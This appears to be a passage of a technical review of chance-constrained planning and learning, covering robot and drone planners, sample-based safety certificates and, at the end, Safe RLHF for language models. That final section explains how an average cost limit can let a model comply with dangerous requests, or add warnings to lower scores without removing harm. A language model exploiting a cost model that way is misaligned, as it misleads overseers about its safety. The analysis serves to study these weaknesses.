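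Particle Control samples possible disturbances instead of using Boole's inequality, and looks for a path on which at most 1% of the samples fail. With 100 samples, its plans failed at twelve times the allowed rate. The optimiser can fit the path to those particular samples and pass close to the obstacle where none of them land. The method becomes exact with infinitely many samples, but a single case with 300 took 77 minutes, and 1,000 needed more memory than the computer had.

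A fourth planner, tested on 100 maps, used a fixed penalty for each step inside the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, its failure probability ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending only on where the obstacle stood. With a penalty of 100, it ranged from 0.9% to 12%. The delivery robot in the first section had the same problem.

The complete planner also stayed within its risk limits. On a course with two waypoints, limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% gave measured failure rates of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. The last rate is about 95 failures in ten million runs, too few for the simulation alone to distinguish it from a rate slightly above the limit. An older planner that ignored uncertainty hit an obstacle in 94% of runs. In an indoor test, p-Sulu took a narrow passage at a cost of 1.21 with a 10% risk limit, and a detour at a cost of 3.64 with a 1% limit.

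Ono and colleagues argue that Boole's inequality adds little conservatism in practice. If the stages fail independently, the unused part of a risk limit Δ is of order Δ², so a limit of 1% leaves a true failure probability above 0.99%. If N constraints always fail together, the unused share rises to (N − 1)/N. They expect most real problems to be closer to the first case, because a vehicle that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another. With very short time steps, however, the sum can count one collision many times, because a vehicle inside an obstacle is probably still inside it a moment later.

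In simulated air-taxi flights off Massachusetts, p-Sulu's probability of entering a no-fly zone was only about a quarter of the 0.01% limit. Its plans cost 11% to 14% more than those of the older planner, which entered the zones in 23% to 37% of runs.

### Which versions of the problem are hard

For a fully observed MDP with a moderate number of states, the linear program over visits finds the best policy exactly, without Boole's inequality. This works because the failure probability equals the expected value of a cost of 1 that is incurred only once, when the agent fails, so a limit on that expected cost is also a limit on the failure probability. Ono and colleagues write that constrained MDPs cannot guarantee a bound on the probability of a violation because they limit only expected costs. That is true of costs in general, but not of this one.

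The problem becomes hard when the constraint applies to a total. Suppose a courier passes n parcels in a fixed order and can take or leave each one. Parcel i has value vᵢ and weight wᵢ. The courier wants to maximize the total value taken while keeping the total weight within W with probability 1. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even though nothing in it is random. A planner that could quickly solve every chance-constrained MDP with a budget could therefore quickly solve every knapsack problem.

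If the weights are small whole numbers, the planner can add the remaining capacity to the state, as with the toll budget in the driver's example. Overload then becomes an ordinary failure state, and the linear program works again.

Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem hard again, as in other constrained MDPs, even when failure is a state. If a run has several stages, each offering a risky option with a different value and risk, choosing which options to take within a total risk limit of 3% is much like packing a knapsack, with risk in place of weight.

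Large chance-constrained MDPs are also hard to solve because the best action in a state depends on how much risk the rest of the policy takes. Ayton and Williams (2018) report in *Vulcan* that earlier algorithms either needed strong heuristics or could handle at most millions of states.

### Risk when the agent cannot see the state

A drone in fog cannot determine its exact position. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but cannot see the state directly. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after each action and observation. A planner can treat beliefs as states and search a tree that branches at every action and every possible observation.

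The probability of failing now or later is called the execution risk. If p is the probability of failing now and p′ the probability of failing later given that the agent has not failed yet, then

execution risk = p + (1 − p)p′,

where p′ is an average over the next observations. Suppose p is 1%. With probability 0.8 the drone will see clear air, after which its later risk is 0.5%, and with probability 0.2 it will see fog, after which the risk is 6%. Then p′ is 1.6% and the execution risk is about 2.6%, within a limit of 3%.

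*RAO\** (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) presents an algorithm of the same name that searches this tree for the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. The algorithm never overestimates the execution risk of unexplored branches, so it can discard those that are too risky early. In the drone's case, a limit of 3% leaves at most 0.02/0.99, or 2.02%, for p′. Even if clear air brought no risk, the risk after fog could be at most 2.02%/0.2, or about 10%. If the estimated risk after fog is 12%, the planner can drop the action without exploring it further.

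Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that an action can pass this kind of test and still be unacceptable. Later risks of 1% in clear air and 8% in fog can each fit within the limit if the other branch is safe enough, but together they give an execution risk of 3.4%, which exceeds it. The planner therefore has to check the surviving actions again.

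Zhitnikov and Indelman also object to the constraint itself, because it averages over what the agent may observe. A drone in fog faces a 6% risk under a plan that meets a 3% limit. They acknowledge that RAO\* reduces this problem somewhat by enforcing the constraint from every belief in the tree. Their own constraint requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent's observations lead to a sequence of beliefs that each give a probability of at least δ of being in a safe state. If δ is 0.97, ε is 0.05 and the 6% risk comes at the next step, the planner rejects the drone's plan, because fog occurs 20% of the time and ε allows only 5%.

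In this form, pruning determines whether an action is acceptable. In simulations, the new algorithms were much faster than the chance-constrained baseline and performed equally well on collisions. But the 3% in this example applies to each moment separately, so an owner who cares about the total risk would still need the chance constraint.

### Stopping the search early

An agent often has to act before the search has finished. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) shows that RAO\* can then badly underestimate the risk. RAO\* uses risk estimates that are never too high, which is suitable for pruning but can't guarantee safety.

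In their example, the failure probability may be at most 2/3. RAO\* has explored all but one of the relevant routes and assigns the unexplored state a risk of 0. It selects an action whose known risk is 1/4, which is within the limit. The unexplored state actually adds another 1/2, so any deterministic policy that takes the action fails with probability 3/4. Continuing the search would reveal this, but a user who stops it early gets no warning.

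Their algorithm, risk-aware POMCP, starts from the opposite assumption. It simulates many runs and stores those that succeed, meaning those whose total payoff reaches a required level. Every continuation that it has not yet found to succeed counts as a failure. The upper bound on risk therefore starts at 1 and falls as the search goes on. For an action a, the bound is

U(a) = 1 − Σ P(o)(1 − U(o)),

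where the sum runs over the observations o that may follow. If the drone has found a plan that always succeeds in clear air and nothing yet for fog, its bound is 0.2. Once it finds a plan that succeeds half the time in fog, the bound falls to 0.1.

The algorithm then treats the stored runs as a small constrained MDP and solves its linear program to get a probability for each action. After the agent acts and receives an observation, the algorithm assigns the resulting branch its share of the permitted risk.

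Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the bound is u after the first search and the user's limit is α, the agent fails with probability at most the larger of u and α. With a bound of 10% and a limit of 3%, the program can report that it cannot guarantee 3%. It then minimises risk instead of pursuing reward. The plan may still be unsafe, but the user knows about this possibility before the agent takes its first action.

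Chatterjee and colleagues tested the method on mazes with up to 67,584 states, in which a robot attempts risky tasks. The planner had 5 seconds of computing before the first action and 0.1 seconds before each later one. Randomised policies had far higher average payoffs than deterministic ones, with 1,167 against 645 at a risk limit of 41%, and 696 against 107 in a smaller maze with a limit of 30%. The researchers plot the measured risk over 1,000 runs per setting and describe the stated risk as approximately a lower bound on it. By their theorem it should be an upper bound, so this description is weak evidence that the limit held. Limits of 30% and 41% are far above what a safety engineer would ask for, and the guarantee requires exact belief updates, which slow down the search.

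### Predicting failure with a neural network

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) gives up the guarantee so that it can handle larger problems. Like AlphaZero, it combines tree search with a neural network that learns from the search. The network takes a summary of the belief and outputs the expected reward, a probability for each action, and the probability of failure. To train the failure output, the algorithm runs complete episodes and labels each step by whether a failure occurred from then on.

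During the search, the planner combines immediate and predicted risk using the formula for execution risk and averages the results for each action. It treats failing now and failing later as independent, which can overstate the risk. Suppose the drone's rotor has a 10% chance of being defective, and a defective rotor always fails at the first turn. If the drone survives that turn, the rotor works and the later risk is zero, so the true total is 10%. Using 10% again for the second turn gives an estimate of 19%. An optional discount on later failures can lower the estimate.

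An obvious rule would allow only actions whose estimated failure probability F is below the target Δ₀. Since the estimates may be too high, however, this can exclude every action. Moss and colleagues therefore keep a separate threshold Δ at each belief and change it after every new estimate:

- If F is above Δ, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀).
- Otherwise, it falls by ηΔ₀.

Here η sets the step size. With a target of 1%, one estimate above the threshold raises it as much as 99 estimates below it would lower it. The planner also keeps Δ between the lowest and highest estimates at that belief, so the safest action is always available. It then applies the larger of Δ and Δ₀, so the effective limit may be looser than the target but never stricter.

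The update rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method by Gibbs and Candès. If we ignore the upper and lower limits, the threshold stays level on average when 1% of the new estimates exceed it. These are estimates in a search tree, so this does not imply that 1% of runs fail. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that planning with approximations may miss the target, despite the convergence result for the original method.

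ConstrainedZero was tested on three tasks. In the first, LightDark, an agent that is unsure of its position has to stop at the right spot. In the second, an aircraft has to avoid another one without raising unnecessary alerts. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground without letting any leak. The table gives failure rates over 100 random seeds.

| Task | Target | ConstrainedZero | With a fixed threshold | Search without the network |
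|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

The measured rates match the targets, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a target of 1%, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. For carbon storage, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%.

The fixed threshold is never looser than the adaptive one, yet it led to far more failures. Moss and colleagues say this is because it does not respond to the outcomes of the agent's actions. Their formula for choosing actions may also contribute, because it gives a score of zero to every action above the threshold. If all actions are above the fixed threshold, a slightly risky action scores the same as a disastrous one, whereas the adaptive threshold still separates them.

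On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also ran the same kind of planner with failure penalties from 10 to 1,000 in place of the threshold. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than any of these. By the end of training, the network had learned much of the skill itself. Its action probabilities gave failure rates of 1%, 0% and 6% without any search.

### The model and the world

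Some of these methods bound the failure probability more firmly than others, but they all do so under an assumed model. Ono and colleagues' simulations draw disturbances from the same distribution that their planner assumes, so they test the inequality and the solver but not whether that distribution matches the real wind.

Such errors matter more when the risk limit is small. Suppose the true standard deviation of the drone's position is 20% larger than the value used in planning. A margin meant for a 1% risk is then 1.94 true standard deviations instead of 2.33, and the risk is 2.6%. A margin meant for a 0.001% risk, the level that Ono and colleagues suggest for an air taxi's passengers, gives a risk of about 0.019%, which is 19 times the limit. The shape of the distribution also matters, because a margin of more than four standard deviations is enough only if extreme gusts are as rare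 as they would be under a normal distribution.

The model may also leave out part of the run. The p-Sulu planner checks the vehicle's position only at separate time steps, and one of its published paths appears to cut across the corner of an obstacle between two steps. In the air-taxi test, the steps were 60 seconds apart and the top speed was 250 metres per second, so the aircraft could fly up to 15 kilometres between checks. The 0.01% limit on entering a no-fly zone does not cover those stretches. Ono and colleagues note that stricter constraints can deal with this.

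Representing a belief with samples can lead a planner to miss risk in a similar way. On LightDark, ConstrainedZero represented the belief by 500 sampled states. If all have equal weight, the smallest nonzero risk it can represent at one step is 0.2%. That is precise enough for a target of 1%, but a planner with a target of 0.01% could miss a risk twenty times its limit because none of the sampled states happened to be unsafe.

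## Learning policies under a chance constraint

A planner with a known model can calculate how often a policy will fail, but a learning agent has to estimate this from samples. Learning therefore requires both finding a policy that respects the limit on failures and confirming from limited data that it does. Early methods focused on finding the policy and relied on testing to check it. For small problems, a method from September 2026 guarantees in advance that any policy it returns will respect the limit, but it may end without finding one.

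### Raising the weight on reward

Geibel and Wysotzki, whose paper first appeared in 2005, let the agent learn two values for each action. Q(s, a) is the usual expected reward, and R(s, a) is the probability of ending in a failure state. For a fixed weight w, the agent takes the action with the highest

wQ(s, a) − R(s, a).

Training starts at w = 0, where only safety matters. The resulting policy shows roughly how safe the agent can be, and so whether it can meet the limit. The algorithm then raises w in small steps and retrains the agent each time, until the failure probability from some starting state exceeds the limit.

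The delivery robot would begin at the depot. It would switch to route B at a weight of about 0.0017 and to route A at about 0.0175. Route A exceeds the 3% limit, so the algorithm would go back to route B.

If reward and risk share a discount factor, weighting reward by w is equivalent to penalizing each failure by 1/w. The algorithm therefore automates the search for a penalty, and like any fixed penalty, it can miss the best deterministic policy that satisfies the risk limit.

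Geibel and Wysotzki first tested the algorithm on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them failure states, where 21% of moves went in a wrong direction. The probability of failure could be at most 13% from each of the other 25 squares. A policy that only maximized reward exceeded this limit from two squares, while the algorithm's policy met it from all 25.

In their main test, the agent controlled the outflow of a tank upstream of a distillation column. It had to keep the outflow close to a target for 16 steps without letting the tank get too full or too empty. The table shows the squared deviation from the target, averaged over ten training runs for the learned controllers. The planned controller comes from Li and colleagues (2002), who assumed a linear system and normally distributed inflows.

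| Controller | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in advance, by Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, without seeing the tank level | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacting to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The third controller did best, but it had information that the planned controller did not use. The second is the fairer comparison, and it beat the planned controller at one limit and lost to it at the other. In a harder version of the problem, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within set ranges. The agent's failure probability never fell below 6.2%, so no weight would have produced a policy that met a 3% limit.

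The algorithm has no performance guarantee in advance, as Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge, so a user has to estimate the risk of the finished policy. If the user chooses among many policies by their estimated risks, the estimate for the chosen policy will tend to be too low. Suppose 20 policies each fail 4% of the time and the limit is 3%. If each is tested on 1,000 runs, it has about a 6% chance of staying within the limit by luck. There is about a 70% chance that at least one policy does so, and the user would then pick a policy that exceeds the limit.

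### Why the budget has to be in the state

A failure that happens at most once is an ordinary expected cost, so the theory of constrained MDPs applies to it. A limit on the probability of a high total cost is different. In the earlier two-stage example, the agent could take a careful action with cost 0 or a profitable one with cost 4 at each stage, and the total was not to exceed 5. Consider two plans that each begin with a coin toss:

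- **Both or neither.** On heads, the agent takes the profitable action at both stages, and on tails at neither.
- **One or the other.** On heads, it takes the profitable action only at the first stage, and on tails only at the second.

Under either plan, the agent takes the profitable action half the time at each stage, and the expected total cost is 4. But the first plan costs 8 on half of its runs, while the second never costs more than 4. The linear program for constrained MDPs describes a policy only by how often it takes each action in each state, so it represents both plans identically.

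A policy halfway between two feasible policies can also be infeasible. Taking the profitable action only at the first stage, or only at the second, never exceeds the budget. The policy halfway between these two takes it with probability 1/2 at each stage, independently, and exceeds the budget on a quarter of its runs.

Adding the remaining budget b to the state, as for the driver with a toll budget, lets the program distinguish the plans and turns overspending into an ordinary failure state. For a policy that takes action a in state s with budget b at step h, the probability of overspending is

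q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − c(s, a), h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value is 1 once the budget is negative, and 0 if the run ends before that happens.

### From 2017 to 2025

Most learning methods in the following years were designed to satisfy the chance constraint but did not prove from the data that the final policy satisfied it. The value-at-risk method by Chow and colleagues (2017) adds the budget to the state and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier along with the policy. In the tests by Skalse and colleagues described earlier, this method kept the agent fairly safe in the grid task but not in the cart-pole task.

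For chemical process control, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) tightened the constraints by margins called backoffs. They used a black-box optimiser to choose margins so that the policy met the original constraints with the required probability. The separated proportional-integral Lagrangian by Peng and colleagues (2021) resembles the PID controller for expected costs but has no derivative term. It also limits the integral term while the probability of safety is far below the required level, so that the multiplier does not overshoot.

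Lu and Yi observe that guarantees for such methods usually concern an approximation of the constraint, convergence in the limit or a local optimum. The closest earlier finite-sample result is by Yi, Lu and Wu (2025), who estimate the violation probability separately for each deterministic policy. In September 2026, Lu and Yi replaced these separate estimates with a single dataset that covers every policy.

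### Rounding the budget

Their method needs a finite table of violation probabilities, but a run may never end and a budget can take any value. It therefore rounds both, always towards caution. In their power-grid test, the discount factor is 0.85 and the total discounted overload should not exceed 0.30. The rounding has three steps:

1. Stop counting after 48 steps. Everything later can add at most 0.005, so subtract 0.005 from the budget.
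2. Divide the remaining 0.295 into units of 0.0015 and round down, which gives 196 units.
3. Round the discounted cost of each step up to a whole number of units.

A run that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the real one, but a run within the real budget may exceed the rounded one. Over 48 steps, the rounding can use up as much as 0.005 + 48 × 0.0015 = 0.077, about a quarter of the budget. If a policy's runs often use just under 0.30 of the budget's units, the policy may fail the rounded test even though it meets the constraint. Finer units reduce this loss but make the table larger.

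### The pessimistic recursion

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it draws n next states for every pair of state and action and records how often each one occurs. It then considers every distribution that is reasonably compatible with those frequencies. Compatible means that the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the distribution is at most

κ = [(d₀ − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(|S||A|/ζ)] / n.

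Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, d₀ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to, and ζ is the permitted probability that the whole guarantee fails.

Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, d₀ is 2 and ζ is 5%. If an action led to failure in 10 of 1,000 samples, failure probabilities up to about 3.7% are compatible with the data. With 100 failures in 10,000 samples, the upper limit is only 1.7%. With no failures in 1,000 samples, it is still 1.4%.

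The Bellman distributional certificate is the recursion for q with the worst compatible distribution at every step:

q̄(s, b, h) = max Σ p(s′) q̄(s′, b′, h + 1).

The maximum is over all compatible distributions p, and b′ is the budget left after the rounded cost. With probability at least 1 − ζ, all the true distributions are compatible, in which case q̄ is never below the true violation probability. This holds for every policy simultaneously because the same samples are used for all of them. The agent can therefore compare millions of policies and pick the best without the selection effect that made the 20 policies above look safe.

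Algorithm 1 puts the parts together:

1. Draw the samples and build the sets of compatible distributions.
2. Calculate q̄ for the candidate policies, and estimate their rewards from the observed frequencies.
3. Among the candidates with q̄ at most δ − ¾ρ, choose the one with the highest estimated reward. Here δ is the permitted violation probability and ρ is a safety margin.
4. If no candidate qualifies, return "unresolved".

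The last step is unusual because most methods in this field always return a policy, however unsafe. "Unresolved" can mean that no safe policy exists or that there are too few samples, and the user cannot tell which.

### Upper and lower bounds on the number of samples

According to Theorem 1, the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − ζ if the total number of samples is at least of the order of

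d₀|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

apart from logarithmic factors. Success means that the policy satisfies the original chance constraint, not just the rounded one. Its reward is also within ε of the best candidate whose rounded violation probability is at most δ − ρ, if the solver finds the exact optimum among the candidates.

The first term comes from the need to estimate reward accurately, and the second from the need to estimate safety accurately. The first term depends more steeply on 1 − γ because reward can add up over the whole run, whereas a violation either happens or does not.

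Theorem 2 gives a lower bound of the same form. For a fixed d₀, some problems require that many samples from any learner, again up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound by Yi, Lu and Wu grew with the square of the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. In the power-grid test, which has 176 states, the square alone adds a factor of 176.

### Two tests of the certificate

Lu and Yi first built a small problem with eight decision states. In each state, a safe action earns 0.45 and leads to an accident 0.2% of the time. A risky action earns between 0.72 and 0.87 and leads to an accident between 1.4% and 4% of the time.

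The other test simulates a standard power grid with 14 nodes and a battery at one of them. The agent charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle, and the cost measures how badly a line is overloaded. Both tests compare the certificate with a constrained MDP whose limit on expected cost is strict enough to guarantee the chance constraint.

| | Eight-state problem | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
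| Permitted violation probability | 13% | 15% |
| Candidate policies | 256 | 145 |
| Trials per sample size | 150 | 60 |
| Always unresolved | up to 1,000 samples per pair | up to 1,000 samples per pair |
| Always returned a policy | from 5,000 | from 2,000 |
| Returned policies that broke the bound | 0 of 1,830 | 0 of 599 |
| Average reward with many samples | 4.400 | 4.464 |
| Best feasible candidate | 4.404 | 4.464 |
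| Constrained MDP with many samples | 3.908 | 4.455 |

None of the 2,429 returned policies broke its bound, although the guarantee allowed a 5% chance of error in each trial. This caution required many samples. The power grid has 880 state-action pairs, so even 880,000 samples were too few to produce a policy.

The gain over the constrained MDP was about 13% in the first problem but only 0.2% on the power grid, where the main advantage was that the certificate needed fewer samples. The constrained MDP returned no policy with 10,000 samples per pair and always returned one with 20,000 or more.

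Theorem 1 greatly overestimates how many samples these tests need. With the margin of 0.0035 and the other settings of the power-grid test, the condition in its proof would require roughly ten billion samples per pair, but 2,000 were enough in practice. The theorem has to cover candidates whose violation probability is just below the limit, whereas with 145 candidates the algorithm can often find a good one further below the limit.

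Both constraints also discount the cost, so a late accident may not count as a violation. In the eight-state problem, an accident costs 1, the budget is 0.50 and γ is 0.95. An accident at step 13 has a discounted cost of 0.513, which exceeds the budget. At step 14 the discounted cost is 0.488, so an accident then or later stays within the budget. On the power grid, a line could carry the highest possible overload forever from step 20 without exceeding the budget of 0.30. A designer who cares about late accidents would need a discount factor much closer to 1, which requires more samples.

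### Policies with random choices

Algorithm 1 covers only deterministic policies. For randomised ones, Lu and Yi train a policy by gradient steps against the stricter limit δ − 2ρ, then test it on fresh runs. They use 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ² test runs per constraint, where m is the number of constraints. Their method accepts the policy if the measured violation rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ, and otherwise returns "unresolved".

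This avoids the selection effect more simply, because the algorithm tests a single policy on runs that played no part in choosing it. An accepted policy is safe with probability at least 1 − ζ. Training guarantees much less, only that the policy approximately meets the conditions for a local optimum. Such a policy may still be poor or fail the test.

On the eight-state problem, training took 168 million runs and the test another 602,267. The tested policy had a measured violation rate of 12.62%, or 12.79% with the margin, so the algorithm accepted it under the limit of 13%. Its true rate was 12.60%. Its reward was 4.295, while the best deterministic candidate had a reward of 4.404 and a separate numerical search found a randomised policy with a reward of 4.510. Part of the shortfall arises because the theory requires the algorithm to pick its candidate at random from all the policies in training.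 The last of these policies had a reward of 4.362 and also met the limit.

### What the certificate takes for granted

The first assumption is that the agent has a simulator it can start in any state, with any action, as often as needed. A learner on a real power grid cannot put a line into extreme overload 5,000 times to see what happens next. A simulator makes the certificate possible, but the certificate bounds the violation probability only in the simulator. An error in the simulated weather or demand has the same effect as a wrong model in planning.

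The second assumption is that each action leads to only a few possible next states and that the designer knows an upper limit, d₀, on their number. The power grid has four, one for each level of demand, while a drone in gusty wind might have a thousand. The required number of samples grows in proportion to d₀, so the drone would need about 250 times as many samples per state-action pair as the grid.

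The third is a planner that finds the best candidate under the constraint, a problem that is NP-hard in general for deterministic policies. The tests checked every candidate instead, which is easy with 256 or 145 policies. But with 50 states and two actions, there are already about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies, even counting only those that don't depend on the budget.

None of the candidate policies in the two tests of Algorithm 1 took the remaining budget into account. The grid policies, for example, charge and discharge according to the price, the demand and the state of the battery. The table tracks the budget to calculate the risk, but the battery behaves the same whether the run has used 10% of its budget or 90%. The tests therefore support the certificate as a check on a short list of policies. They do not show whether anyone can find good policies that become more careful as the budget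 runs out, which was the original reason for adding the budget to the state.

### When the permitted probability is small

The limits of 13% and 15% are high for a safety constraint. The guarantee is relative to candidates whose violation probability is at most δ − ρ, so ρ cannot exceed δ, since a probability cannot be negative. The safety term in Theorem 1 contains 1/ρ², so it is at least of the order of 1/δ². Lowering the limit from 3% to 0.1% increases this minimum 900-fold.

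Lu and Yi call the sample requirements unavoidable because the lower bound matches the upper bound, but their proof does not establish this when δ, the permitted probability of violating the budget, is small. In the hard problems used to derive the safety term, an agent that always takes the safe action still violates the budget 22% to 23% of the time, and δ is set higher than that by the margin ρ. The problems used to derive the reward term have no costs. The theorem thus shows that a narrow margin requires many samples when δ is above 22%.

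Failure rates should be easier to estimate to a given absolute error when failures are rare. If the true rate is δ, an estimate from N runs has a standard error of about √(δ/N). Telling a rate of δ/2 from a rate of δ requires an error that is a fixed fraction of δ, so the number of runs grows as 1/δ, not 1/δ². Lowering δ from 3% to 0.1% would then take about 30 times as many runs.

The certificate itself seems to benefit from this. In the example with 100 pairs, the upper bound on the risk of an action with no observed failures was 1.4% after 1,000 samples and would be 0.17% after 10,000, a more than eightfold reduction. If the error shrank only with the square root of n, the reduction would be about threefold. The proof of Theorem 1 loses this advantage because it uses Pinsker's inequality, which gives the same bound for rare and common events. A better proof might replace 1/δ² with something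 closer to 1/δ, but nobody has yet shown this for the certificate.

### Constraints that never expire

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, August 2026) deals with the late accidents that a discounted budget does not account for. The task cost is still discounted, but the probability of ever leaving a safe region, however late, may be at most ε.

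This is hard to satisfy over an unlimited time. A robot that takes route B every day, with a 1% chance of failure each time, is certain to fail eventually. A policy can meet the bound only if the risk of a first failure at each step shrinks fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay below ε. Control engineers often ensure this by assuming that disturbances have a maximum size. Cordiano and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because a system can also meet the bound if its disturbances fade as it settles down.

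They add three variables to the state. One records whether the run has been safe so far, another equals 1 only at the first violation, and the third is the current discount weight γᵗ. The expected sum of the second variable is the probability of ever leaving the safe region. Geibel and Wysotzki used the same device for failure states, but here the run continues after the failure.

The third variable addresses a difficulty in the older work. Geibel and Wysotzki warned that learning may oscillate when reward is discounted and risk is not, because the best action in a given state then changes with time. With γ = 0.95, the task cost at step 50 has 8% of its initial weight, while a failure keeps its full weight, so the agent should take fewer risks later. A policy that takes the discount weight as an input can make this change.

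The problem is now a constrained MDP. As in the earlier robot example, the algorithm finds the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier before changing it, but here each change is smaller than the last. The multiplier depends on the starting state.

According to Cordiano and colleagues, earlier guarantees for related problems covered only mixture policies or the average over training. They claim that the algorithm converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and feasible.

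The delivery robot is a counterexample to this claim. Even as the multiplier settled, the policy would keep switching between route A and route B, and only the average failure probability would approach 3%. The proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, but here they do not. No deterministic policy could be optimal either, because mixing the two routes gives a higher expected reward. In systems with continuous noise, small random differences in position can sometimes replace explicit randomization, so the claim may hold in many practical problems, but it still needs an extra condition.

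For continuous states, Cordiano and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the optimal cost for a range of multipliers. They know the system's equations, so they calculate the networks' training targets from simulated disturbances. In their test, a vehicle has to reach a target while keeping the probability of hitting a rectangular obstacle to at most 10%.

From one starting point, the learned controller hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs. A standard predictive controller, which planned six steps ahead and had to avoid the obstacle under 25 sampled sequences of disturbances, hit it in 17%. The learned controller also had a lower cost (528 versus 672) and took 0.01 seconds per decision instead of almost 3.

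Part of the lower cost comes from the joint chance constraint. Once the vehicle has hit the obstacle, further violations do not change the failure probability, so the learned controller takes the lowest-cost path to the target even if it leads through the obstacle. This is optimal under the constraint, but it would be a bad policy for a vehicle whose second collision does as much damage as its first.

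The researchers then tried 185 starting points around the obstacle, with 500 runs from each. The measured failure rate was within the 10% limit for 168 points, between 10% and 20% for 11, and above 20% for six, with a maximum of about 71%. Sampling error may explain some of the rates between 10% and 20%, since the standard error at a true rate of 10% is about 1.3 percentage points. Cordiano and colleagues attribute such deviations to approximation errors or too little training data. The networks had learned from 200 sampled positions, half of them close to the obstacle.

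## Cost limits in language-model training

In most of the earlier cases, the designer could define a failure, such as a collision or an overloaded power line, and count it in a simulator. A simulator cannot count a chatbot's harmful answers this way, so researchers who want to limit harm in language models train a second neural network to score it and apply the limit to that score.

### Safe RLHF

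Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make language models more helpful. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this single score into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and treated training as a constrained MDP.

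This CMDP has one decision. The state is the prompt x, the action is the complete answer y, and then the run ends. The language model writes the answer token by token, but the reward and cost scores arrive only with the last token. Unless the conversation continues, risk therefore can't build up over several stages as it did in the ten-stage example. Dai and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

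Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels. If y is the more harmful answer of a pair and y′ the less harmful one, the loss is

−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s C(y)) − log σ(s′ C(y′)),

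where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and s and s′ are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher score. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to score at most 0. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

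*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this an "expected safety constraint". The number d tightens it. Dai and colleagues set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two. They trained the model with PPO-Lagrangian and updated the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ + d),

where C̄ is a moving average of the cost and α is a learning rate. An extra penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from.

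The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the starting model, Alpaca-7B, is small and dates from 2023. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

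### What an average score allows

The training limit required the average score to be at most 0, which does not fix the share of harmful answers at 2.45% or any other figure. Suppose every harmful answer scores a and every harmless one scores −b. If a share h of the answers is harmful, the average is ha − (1 − h)b, which is at most 0 whenever h ≤ b/(a + b).

| Score of a harmful answer | Score of a harmless answer | Largest harmful share, limit 0 | Largest harmful share, limit −3 |
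|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 17% | no policy qualifies |
| 5 | −5 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | −10 | 83% | 58% |

In the first row, a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time has an average of −0.8, well below a limit of 0. Training can also lower the average without removing any harmful answers, for example by adding warnings to harmless recipes if the cost model gives recipes with warnings lower scores. Szepesvári's two-state example had the same weakness, because a surplus in one state offset violations in another.

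The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts request something dangerous, and the model always complies, with a cost score of 4. If its other answers score −2, the average is −1.4, so the model meets the limit despite complying with every dangerous request. If such requests rise to half of all prompts, the average rises to +1 even though the model hasn't changed.

Errors in the cost model add to the problem. In the last two rounds, Dai and colleagues' cost models classified about 85% of test answers correctly. If half of all answers were harmful and the cost model misclassified 15% of each kind, training that only removed answers with positive scores would leave a set in which 15% of answers were harmful, even though every score was below zero. Training for reward could raise this share if the harmful answers the cost model misses are also the most helpful ones.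 The measured share of 2.45% is much lower, probably in part because Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model on new answers in each round.

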